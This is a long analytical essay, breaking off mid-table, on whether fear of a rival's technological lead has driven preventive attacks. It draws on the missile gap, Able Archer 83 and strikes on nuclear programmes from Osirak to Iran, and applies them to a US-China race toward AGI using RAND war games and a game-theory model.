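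In its history, the CIA blames an "information gap" that spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. But people also had motives for believing the higher numbers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, produced the most alarming estimates. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and Day rejects the common claim that officials had not told him about the doubts. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a set of talking points, says that the agency's estimates "contributed" to the crisis but "did not cause it". The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the political history gives it some support.

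When the United States feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, it responded by building weapons. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare helped to establish patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted through the Cold War and beyond. The scare didn't lead to an American attack on the Soviet Union. One reason may be that believing the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles gave Americans more reason to want to destroy them, but also more reason to fear retaliation with any that survived. The United States was also well ahead in long-range bombers, so a Soviet lead in missiles would not have left it defenceless.

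### From the missile gap to Cuba

The Soviet Union turned out to be the one with reason to worry. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said in a public speech that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The following year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory but many of shorter range, so putting some in Cuba was a quick and fairly cheap way to narrow the gap.

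Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, which was a reasonable fear after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, but he added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. Some historians think he hoped to improve his position in the dispute over Berlin. He could easily have had all these motives, and no document settles which was decisive.

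If the nuclear balance was an important motive for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, the crisis is a warning about how a state that is behind may respond. He tried to catch up quickly rather than attack, and the United States considered the missiles intolerable. Anatolii Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that the crisis was the only time in the Cold War when the two countries were in real danger of fighting each other.

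### Soviet fear of American technology

Of the four cases, the Soviet Union in the early 1980s is the closest to the worry about AI, because its leaders feared that American technology would take away their second-strike capability.

Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* uses the archives of the Soviet Union's allies to reconstruct the Soviet fear of falling behind. The United States was developing two highly accurate missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, which Soviet officials thought it might use to destroy most of their nuclear forces. Then in March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend against ballistic missiles. The worst Soviet fear was that the United States would strike first with the new missiles and use SDI to stop whatever the Soviet Union had left. The planned arrival of American Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983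 added to the alarm.

Yury Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told his East German counterpart in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. He said they wanted enough military superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". In Fearon's account, a declining state fears this kind of peace.

The United States did expand its military, but it never built the complete shield Reagan had described. Reagan himself guessed that SDI might take 20 years or more. Soviet leaders therefore had time, and they used some of it to seek better relations. Andropov told Vice President Bush in November 1982 that he wanted a "businesslike dialogue".

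Operation RYAN, named after the Russian acronym for nuclear missile attack, was a joint effort by the KGB and allied intelligence services to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. Its planners considered indicators such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, the dispersal of blood banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. They wanted a computer system to combine the evidence.

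A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described RYAN as part of a "self-reinforcing cycle". Anxious leaders asked for warning signs, and the resulting reports made them more anxious. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain before defecting, said officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it.

Miles thinks this exaggerates RYAN's influence. A KGB research institute was still developing it in 1983, and the planners did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the crisis that RYAN supposedly caused, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it still had to be made. East Germany's spy chief, Markus Wolf, considered it a waste of time.

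### How dangerous was Able Archer?

The supposed crisis came during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The nuclear part of the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November 1983. Some historians think Soviet leaders wrongly believed it was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first.

The strongest evidence of danger comes from American intelligence. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has posted a January 1989 memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. Perroots reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". According to a press report that the Archive has also posted, fighter-bomber divisions had orders to arm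 one squadron in each regiment with nuclear bombs and keep it at 30 minutes' notice.

The advisory board investigated after reading Perroots's memorandum. It interviewed more than 75 people and concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. Able Archer took place every year, but the 1983 version used new procedures and message formats and simulated moving through every stage of alert. A few months later, a Soviet General Staff journal published a complaint that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from real preparations for aggression.

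Miles relies more on what Warsaw Pact governments wrote at the time, and he finds almost no sign of panic:

- East German and Czechoslovak intelligence understood that Able Archer was an exercise, and the East Germans knew much of its script beforehand.
- An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported that the alliance was not preparing for war.
- The Soviet Politburo met on 15 November, after the exercise, and discussed only domestic business. It had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.
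- The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed at that point.

He also traces most of the near-war story to Gordievsky, who described an alarming KGB telegram that no researcher has found in the archives. Several senior Soviet officials, including Mikhail Gorbachev, later said the exercise had never come to their attention.

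Neither side's evidence is complete. Miles could not use most of the KGB's files, and retired officials may not want to admit that they nearly started a nuclear war. Andropov was seriously ill and rarely left his bed, although his security staff recalled no emergency visits. The advisory board worked mainly from Western records and admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". Unredacted (2017), the Archive's blog, objects that many of the Soviet military steps in the board's report are still redacted.

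The argument has continued since the Perroots memorandum became public in February 2021. Miles (2021) responded the following month in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* and kept to his view. In 2025 the State Department removed the memorandum and related records from its official history, after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release an original copy.

Much of the disagreement about Able Archer comes from treating two claims as one. The evidence that Soviet leaders considered a first strike is weak, and Miles is probably right to reject that claim. The evidence that some Soviet air units prepared nuclear weapons is considerably better. Perroots chose not to recommend a matching American alert. The CIA was more sceptical than he was, but it agreed that another officer in his position might have recommended one, with "serious escalatory consequences". The exercise was dangerous if military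 commanders on both sides could have frightened each other in this way, even though the Politburo was discussing domestic business.

Western leaders took the fear seriously, whether or not it was justified. Margaret Thatcher told her ministers to consider how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would misjudge Western intentions and overreact. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that, without being soft on the Soviets, "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of attacking.

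### What the statistics show

Four cases can show what is possible, but not how often a feared decline leads to war. Political scientists have tried to measure that frequency with larger sets of cases, but their results conflict.

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) observed that nobody had yet done a general statistical study of the preventive motive. He gave it a measurable definition, looked for it among pairs of states that went to war, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present, but it had no consistent effect. It may also be common among pairs that stay at peace, in which case finding it before a war doesn't show that it caused the war.

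Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, thought that earlier tests were flawed because preventive war depends on what leaders expect, while most data record the power that states already have. They built a statistical model to forecast future power and found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to attack it.

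This supports Fearon's theory, but war can become more likely and still be very unlikely. Suppose two states have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year. If an expected shift in power tripled that chance, it would still be only 3 in 1,000.

A model's forecast may also differ from what leaders believed. With accurate figures for 1960, a model would have shown the United States ahead in ICBMs, when many Americans were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead. Bell and Johnson's measure is an improvement for steady, visible changes such as economic growth, but it would probably miss a scare based on bad intelligence.

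In the best-known count, the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. These aren't a random sample of independent cases, and even if they were, 16 is so few that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent.

Critics have questioned what Allison counts as a case. Joseph Nye pointed out that Britain, the leading power of the mid-nineteenth century, let Prussia create a powerful German empire and then fought that empire half a century later. This could count as one case of war, or as one of peace followed by one of war. Allison also treats Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as rising powers. That is defensible if they are compared with Britain and the United States over several decades, but both governments went to war partly because they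 thought they were running out of time. His count is therefore little help in judging whether the state behind or the state ahead is more likely to attack.

### The shifts that led to no war

There are far more books about wars than about wars that didn't happen. Researchers who start with famous conflicts and look back for a fear of decline will often find one, but they will miss the governments that had the same fear and took no drastic action.

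German generals who feared decline sought a preventive war on four occasions, but only one led to war. Field Marshal Moltke asked Bismarck for one in 1875 and again in 1887, and General Schlieffen asked for one in 1905. The political leadership refused each time, and according to 1914-1918-online, Schlieffen's request probably contributed to his dismissal. In 1914, Moltke's nephew, the younger Moltke, persuaded the Kaiser and the civilian leaders. Looking only at 1914 would therefore overstate how often the generals' fear of decline led to war.

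The error could be large. If Allison's list omitted 30 power shifts that passed without war, including them would lower the share ending in war from 75 per cent to 26 per cent. Nobody knows how many to add, because a feared shift that produced only a few memoranda from worried officials is easy to overlook.

The data can also be biased in the opposite direction. If the threat of attack deters a state from starting a military programme, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, the shift in power never happens and so is missing from the data. Near-misses attract attention much as wars do. Miles notes that historians know of so few nuclear crises that a new interpretation of one can change their view of the whole subject.

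### How well the cases fit AI

The missile gap is probably the best guide to how a false belief about AI could arise. The most alarming estimates of Soviet missiles came from an organisation that stood to benefit from them, and Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in the companies that promote the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But photographs eventually helped settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had. As Delaney points out, a satellite image can show a data centre but not the capabilities of the models inside it, so a mistaken belief about AI could last longer.

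Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference between the cases that ended in war and those that did not. Germany and Japan took enormous risks in attacking, but neither expected its enemies to destroy its cities within hours. The United States and China are much more like the Cold War superpowers in this respect, so the frequency of wars before 1945 does not apply to them directly.

Germany and Japan also both believed that war was coming whatever they did. One of the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework for AGI is how inevitable conflict appears. An American AI lead would therefore look more dangerous to a Chinese government that already expected a war over Taiwan than to one that expected peace, even if both made the same forecast about AI.

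Japan's case seems to fit the present less well. Its government knew roughly when the oil would run out and saw conquest or a humiliating retreat as the only ways to get more. China has responded to American chip controls mainly by investing in its own industry, which Japan could not do because it had almost no oil of its own.

AI might change the balance of power in a way that has few historical precedents. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) describe large and rapid shifts in economic power as "exceedingly rare", so the statistical studies offer little evidence about an economy that suddenly began to grow several times faster than its rivals. Levy, who studies preventive war, expects leaders to react most strongly to a smaller shift that takes a rival across an important military threshold. AGI could be such a threshold, but if Mitre and Predd are right that nobody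 may be able to tell where it lies, a government might not know when to react.

The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) suggests that a nuclear power can fear a decisive technological defeat for years without attacking. Andropov's government thought the Americans wanted a first-strike capability, and it responded with diplomacy, espionage and a computer project that never worked properly. It had time to do so partly because the planned missile shield was at least a decade or two away. But a government that discovered an intelligence explosion in a rival country might think it had only months.

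## When have states attacked a rival's nuclear programme?

Attacks on nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent for attacking a technology before it matures. Building a bomb takes years of work at a few large sites, and a state's enemies may doubt that they could undo the result once it succeeds. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, beginning with Allied raids on a German-controlled plant in Norway. His count predates the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Governments have also discussed or planned many attacks they never carried out.

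### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. Some American officers, politicians and writers argued for war, or for an ultimatum backed by the threat of war, before the monopoly ended. President Truman never adopted the idea.

The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly partly because the monopoly gave it only a limited military advantage. It had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union felt secure enough to blockade West Berlin that year. American leaders also thought they had more time. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that expects a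 rival's breakthrough four years too late won't attack in time, even if the true date would have alarmed it.

Calls for a preventive strike continued into the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had its own bombs. NSC-68, a secret American strategy review from April 1950, rejected the idea. It argued that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College after he boasted to a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Eisenhower's government formally ruled out preventive war in the mid-1950s.

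### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

Washington came closer to attacking China. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst and most important event of the decade. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how his administration explored ways to prevent one.

Kennedy hoped to act against China's nuclear programme with the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. The immediate aim was to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed measures ranging from propaganda to bombing, including the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic". He saw no guarantee that China would keep a promise made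 under duress, and warned that it might retaliate if the United States acted alone. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in.

In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Plotting against another communist state would have been very awkward for him, and he predicted that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

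The administration then discussed a commando raid with Taiwan's government. Kennedy wondered whether China would shoot down the aircraft, and he did not want another Bay of Pigs. In December, after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It required a very large number of flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

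During Kennedy's first two years in office, nobody in the government comprehensively analysed what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in 1963 and concluded that the bomb would not "alter the real relations of power" for the indefinite future. Because American forces could strike China but not the reverse, China would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless it was under serious attack. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), Johnson also concluded that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this asymmetry, and that American policies needed no change. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told his superior that a cautious China would give the United States less incentive to attack.

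In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. He saw real benefits, since India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs of their own. But he also found serious problems:

- The United States might not know about all the important sites.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground, behind stronger air defences.
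- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would damage American relations with other countries, and would contradict Washington's own claims that a Chinese bomb didn't matter much.

By late summer, American intelligence expected China to test a bomb soon. President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. The Soviet Union still would not help. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. The bomb used enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium and had mistaken a fuel plant for a plutonium reactor, so an attack would have been based on a mistaken understanding of the programme.

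China's nuclear programme was more advanced in 1964 than when Kennedy first worried about it, yet the American case for attacking it had weakened. The officials who lost interest in attacking had mostly changed their minds about what the bomb would do for China. A similar reassessment could calm a government that fears a rival's AI, but the fear could return if the reassessment proved wrong.

### The Soviet Union changes sides

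In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The American reply was discouraging, and President Nixon had already told his advisers that letting the Soviet Union crush China was not in the American interest. The American envoy Averell Harriman had put much the same question to Khrushchev in 1963.

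Fuhrmann believes that the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China. It may also have wanted to frighten China into negotiating, which China agreed to do that autumn. It is unclear from the public record why Soviet leaders held back, but they had good reasons to. China had possessed nuclear weapons for five years, so a strike that missed a few could have brought nuclear retaliation, and even a successful strike might have started a long war with the world's most populous country. American disapproval added to the risks.

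### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and it was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

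There is no agreed estimate of how long Israel's raid on Osirak delayed Iraq, partly because nobody knows whether Iraq could have made a bomb with the reactor. It would have had to remove plutonium without alerting the inspectors or the French. After the raid, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium. Some historians conclude that the raid turned a hesitant programme into a determined one, while its defenders reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. When American aircraft attacked Iraq's nuclear facilities in the 1991 Gulf War, some sites survived because the United States didn't know about them.

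Iraq was already at war with Iran and did little to retaliate at the time. Libya hoped to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union wanted to help. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War, but they missed by a wide margin.

The attack on Syria had fewer consequences. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush wrote in his memoir that the Air Force could have done it easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". Israel carried out the bombing itself that September, before the reactor had begun to operate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, denied that the building had been a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel didn't publicly admit the attack until 2018, which probably made it easier for Syria not to respond. Syria is not known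 to have built another reactor, so this is the clearest success among the attacks.

Iraq and Syria were unusually convenient targets because, as Fuhrmann points out, each depended on one main facility and was not close to having a bomb. Among 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when the attacker has the weakest case under international law.

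### Stuxnet

A state can also try to delay a programme without admitting that it has attacked. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. Both believed that Iran was moving towards the ability to build a nuclear bomb, and American officials reportedly also hoped that sabotage would persuade Israel not to launch air strikes.

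A common estimate is that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. It replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force, but it expanded its cyber forces. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with attacks on US banks between 2011 and 2013, though those attacks may have been retaliation for economic sanctions rather than for Stuxnet. In Fearon's terms, those behind Stuxnet appear to have lost very little, which would make even a short delay to Iran's nuclear programme worthwhile to them.

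### The strikes on Iran

By 2025 Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that bombs usually need. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, US intelligence agencies believed that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. But Iran denied wanting nuclear weapons, and in March 2025 the agencies had said publicly that it was not building any.

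Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the United States and Iran were due to hold a round of talks. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the attack. On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Israeli and American attacks together destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

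The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after another round of talks ended without a deal. American officials called stopping the nuclear programme a key goal of the war, but US forces mainly targeted Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Israel hit several nuclear facilities.

Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ by years. TRT World's *Pentagon says US air strikes 'degraded' Iran's nuclear programme* reports the Pentagon's estimate, and The Straits Times cites anonymous sources for the intelligence agencies' view. The Israeli commentator Ben-Yishai (2026) gives a much longer estimate in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*.

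| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | July 2025 | Programme set back one to two years, probably closer to two |
| US intelligence agencies | After the June 2025 strikes | Iran needs about 9 to 12 months to build a bomb, up from 3 to 6 |
| US intelligence agencies | About two months into the 2026 war | Still about 9 to 12 months |
| Ben-Yishai | June 2026 | Programme delayed three to five years |

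These figures partly measure different things. Iran might need years to replace its enrichment plants but much less time to make one bomb from uranium it has already enriched, if it still has that uranium and can reach it. The Pentagon was also judging its own operation, so the intelligence agencies' less flattering estimate deserves more weight, even though it comes from unnamed officials.

The physical damage from the 2025 strikes on Iran is less disputed than how long they delayed its nuclear programme. The White House says the strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Iranian sources at first called the damage minor, but Iran's foreign minister later admitted "severe and extensive damage" at Fordow. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* cites a July 2025 analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, which found that the strikes had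 significantly disrupted the programme but that underground parts of Natanz and Isfahan had probably survived.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain what happened to the uranium. The IAEA had calculated that Iran possessed 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. In August 2026, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have all of it.

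In a report dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but still had no access to the bombed sites. The agency's inability to check does not mean that Iran is building a bomb.

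One of the clearest results of the attacks is that outsiders now know less about Iran's programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 war. That September it agreed to a framework for renewed inspections, and it let inspectors into some undamaged facilities. But according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Iran stopped implementing the agreement after the UN restored sanctions. It now says it can't discuss restarting inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a suspected programme that outsiders can't see may itself provoke an attack, so the strikes may have increased the risk of more strikes.

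Iran also appears to be adapting. Before the 2026 war, an Israeli research centre reported that Iran was sealing tunnel entrances and moving sensitive equipment to deeper sites. Some Iranian hardliners have since called openly for a bomb, and the death of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei has strengthened their position. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) says that a September 2026 report raised alarm about an underground site that President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. Iran is not publicly known to have decided to build a bomb, but the attacks have given its leaders a stronger reason to want one.

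Iran's retaliation also harmed other countries much more in 2026 than in 2025. Iran restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies, and attacked sites in neighbouring states, including data centres. In June, two months after a truce, Iranian drones heavily damaged a terminal at Kuwait's main airport and killed one person, as the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The earlier strikes on Osirak and in Syria had made attacks on nuclear programmes look fairly low-risk. Iran had a larger programme, more ways to retaliate and, by 2026, less to lose by retaliating.

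### Which programmes do states attack?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study of the question. Its data cover 1941 to 2000 and include every case Fuhrmann and Kreps found in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. They count a use of force as an attack only if a state approved it and it was meant to delay the target's acquisition of a bomb. Attacks are rare, so including cases where a state seriously considered one adds considerably to the data, but deciding which discussions were serious requires judgement.

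One study found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had conflicting foreign policy interests. Its estimated coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is not. Fox and colleagues reran the study's data and code in 2020 and got the same numbers. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the researchers classified the cases correctly.

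Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. They conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they think a rival's nuclear programme is dangerous enough.

Fuhrmann's own case histories make the consequences for the attacker look more important. India's leaders repeatedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but didn't, partly because they feared the world "would condemn us". In 1994 the US defense secretary, William Perry, was ready to risk war over North Korea's programme, but the expected military consequences helped to restrain Washington, and a diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time. Both cases would count as serious consideration of an attack. If the expected consequences mostly affect the final decision, data that group plans with attacks could easily fail to show their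 effect.

The United States and China meet all three of the study's conditions for an American attack on a Chinese programme. They fought each other in Korea, China is highly autocratic and their interests often conflict. But the study includes only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation can't show how a government would respond to the threat of a nuclear counterattack.

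### Would nuclear weapons protect an AI programme?

States have rarely attacked the nuclear facilities of a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann records only one exception, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during a war it was already losing. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then. The Soviet Union planned an attack on China's nuclear facilities in 1969 but did not carry it out.

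A cross-national study published by the Rising Powers Initiative finds a similar pattern in conflict more generally. A state's risk of being attacked by another state rises as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons. Once it has them, the risk falls sharply, but not below that of states that never sought them.

This pattern offers only limited reassurance about AI. Once a state has the bomb, its enemies face a new deterrent, but they also lose much of their motive for a preventive attack because it is too late to stop the state from getting one. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, but neither is thought to have superintelligence, so a rival could still want to stop either of them from developing it. Better comparisons are cases in which a nuclear power was developing something new. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb while the United States was developing the hydrogen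 bomb, and a large nuclear arsenal when Reagan announced the SDI missile defence programme, but it attacked neither project. These cases support deterrence as the explanation, but there are very few of them.

The balance of power between attacker and target also seems to matter. In the attacks of 1981, 2007, 2025 and 2026, the attackers had nuclear weapons and their targets did not, which broadly fits RAND's finding that a monopolist is more likely to start a war. *Unfair fights*, a study of new nuclear programmes and preventive conflict, finds that attacks are more likely when power is very unequal to begin with, and that a rising state approaching parity isn't especially dangerous. China is far closer to the United States in power than Iraq, Syria or Iran ever was. On this evidence, a powerful AI project in a weaker country without nuclear weapons would be more likely to be attacked than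 one in China.

Nuclear weapons may give much less protection against smaller attacks. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) compares pairs of nuclear-armed states and finds that moving from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance is associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. An increase of that size would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 10 in 1,000. Such disputes include threats and shows of force, and most never become wars. They may become more likely because governments take more small risks when they are confident that neither side will use nuclear weapons.

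That would fit Mueller's view that nuclear weapons will discourage large attacks on American or Chinese AI infrastructure, but not all limited or ambiguous ones. Stuxnet is a closer precedent for limited or ambiguous attacks than any of the bombing raids, although Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten the states behind it with.

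## What do war games, models and surveys show?

The historical cases all concern technologies other than AI. Researchers have studied an AI race more directly by asking officials and experts to act out a crisis, and by modeling mathematically what rational governments would do in a simplified race. A few have run experiments or surveys. None of this work directly tests whether a perceived AI lead makes a government more willing to attack, but some of it examines the beliefs that would come before an attack.

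### Two Moonshots

RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise comes closest to the situation in question. In this series, participants play the cabinet-level officials on the US National Security Council's Principals Committee as they discuss a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible courses of action, and the group recommends one to the president.

Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a game. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The participants therefore respond first to the possibility that China may overtake the United States, and then to the possibility that the United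 States may have a monopoly on AGI.

They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own system. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage. Many of their proposals were domestic, such as investing more, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

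Participants' beliefs about first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Those who believed in such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

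The theory of preventive war would predict this link between expecting an advantage and accepting risk. However, RAND's summary doesn't report that anyone proposed an attack, and "countering" Chinese progress could mean export controls as easily as sabotage.

### How much can six games show?

Girven, who has written about the whole series for RAND, says its goal is preparedness rather than prediction. By his count, RAND had run 52 two-hour games using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per game. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average of 12 for an exercise about an AI-generated virus. If Two Moonshots drew groups of the same size, roughly 70 to 80 people took part.

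People in the same room influence each other, so the exercise is closer to six independent observations than to 80. Even if 39 per cent of all such groups would recommend an attack, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none would do so in six games. With 52 games, a rate of about 6 per cent would give the same chance, but RAND's 52 games covered nine different crises.

Participants also brought their own beliefs about AGI. Someone who already distrusts China may both expect a first-mover advantage and favour aggressive measures, without one view causing the other. A stronger test would give randomly chosen groups different intelligence about how long the advantage would last and compare their recommendations.

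A review in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, found similar weaknesses in most of the self-described "analytic" war games it covered. Designers had usually run too few games, without enough controls, and the players' backgrounds created biases that were hard to measure.

The scenario also creates some of the participants' alarm, because they are meeting specifically to discuss a report of a Chinese AGI programme. In reality, the report would be one of many matters before a president, and sceptical officials might ignore it, as Rendall and colleagues expect. And because every participant plays an American official, Two Moonshots can't show how Beijing would react to the news that an American company had AGI, even though China would be the state with a reason to attack if it believed the company.

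### A race with no option to attack

Models avoid the problem of small samples because the modeller specifies what each government wants. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means paying less attention to risk. Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. Four quantities determine the outcome:

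- A is what the first country to reach AGI gains.
- B is what the other country gains.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than a half.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, its expected gain therefore rises by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also bears the cost c.

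Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The extra gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The result depends on whether c is smaller or larger than that:

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
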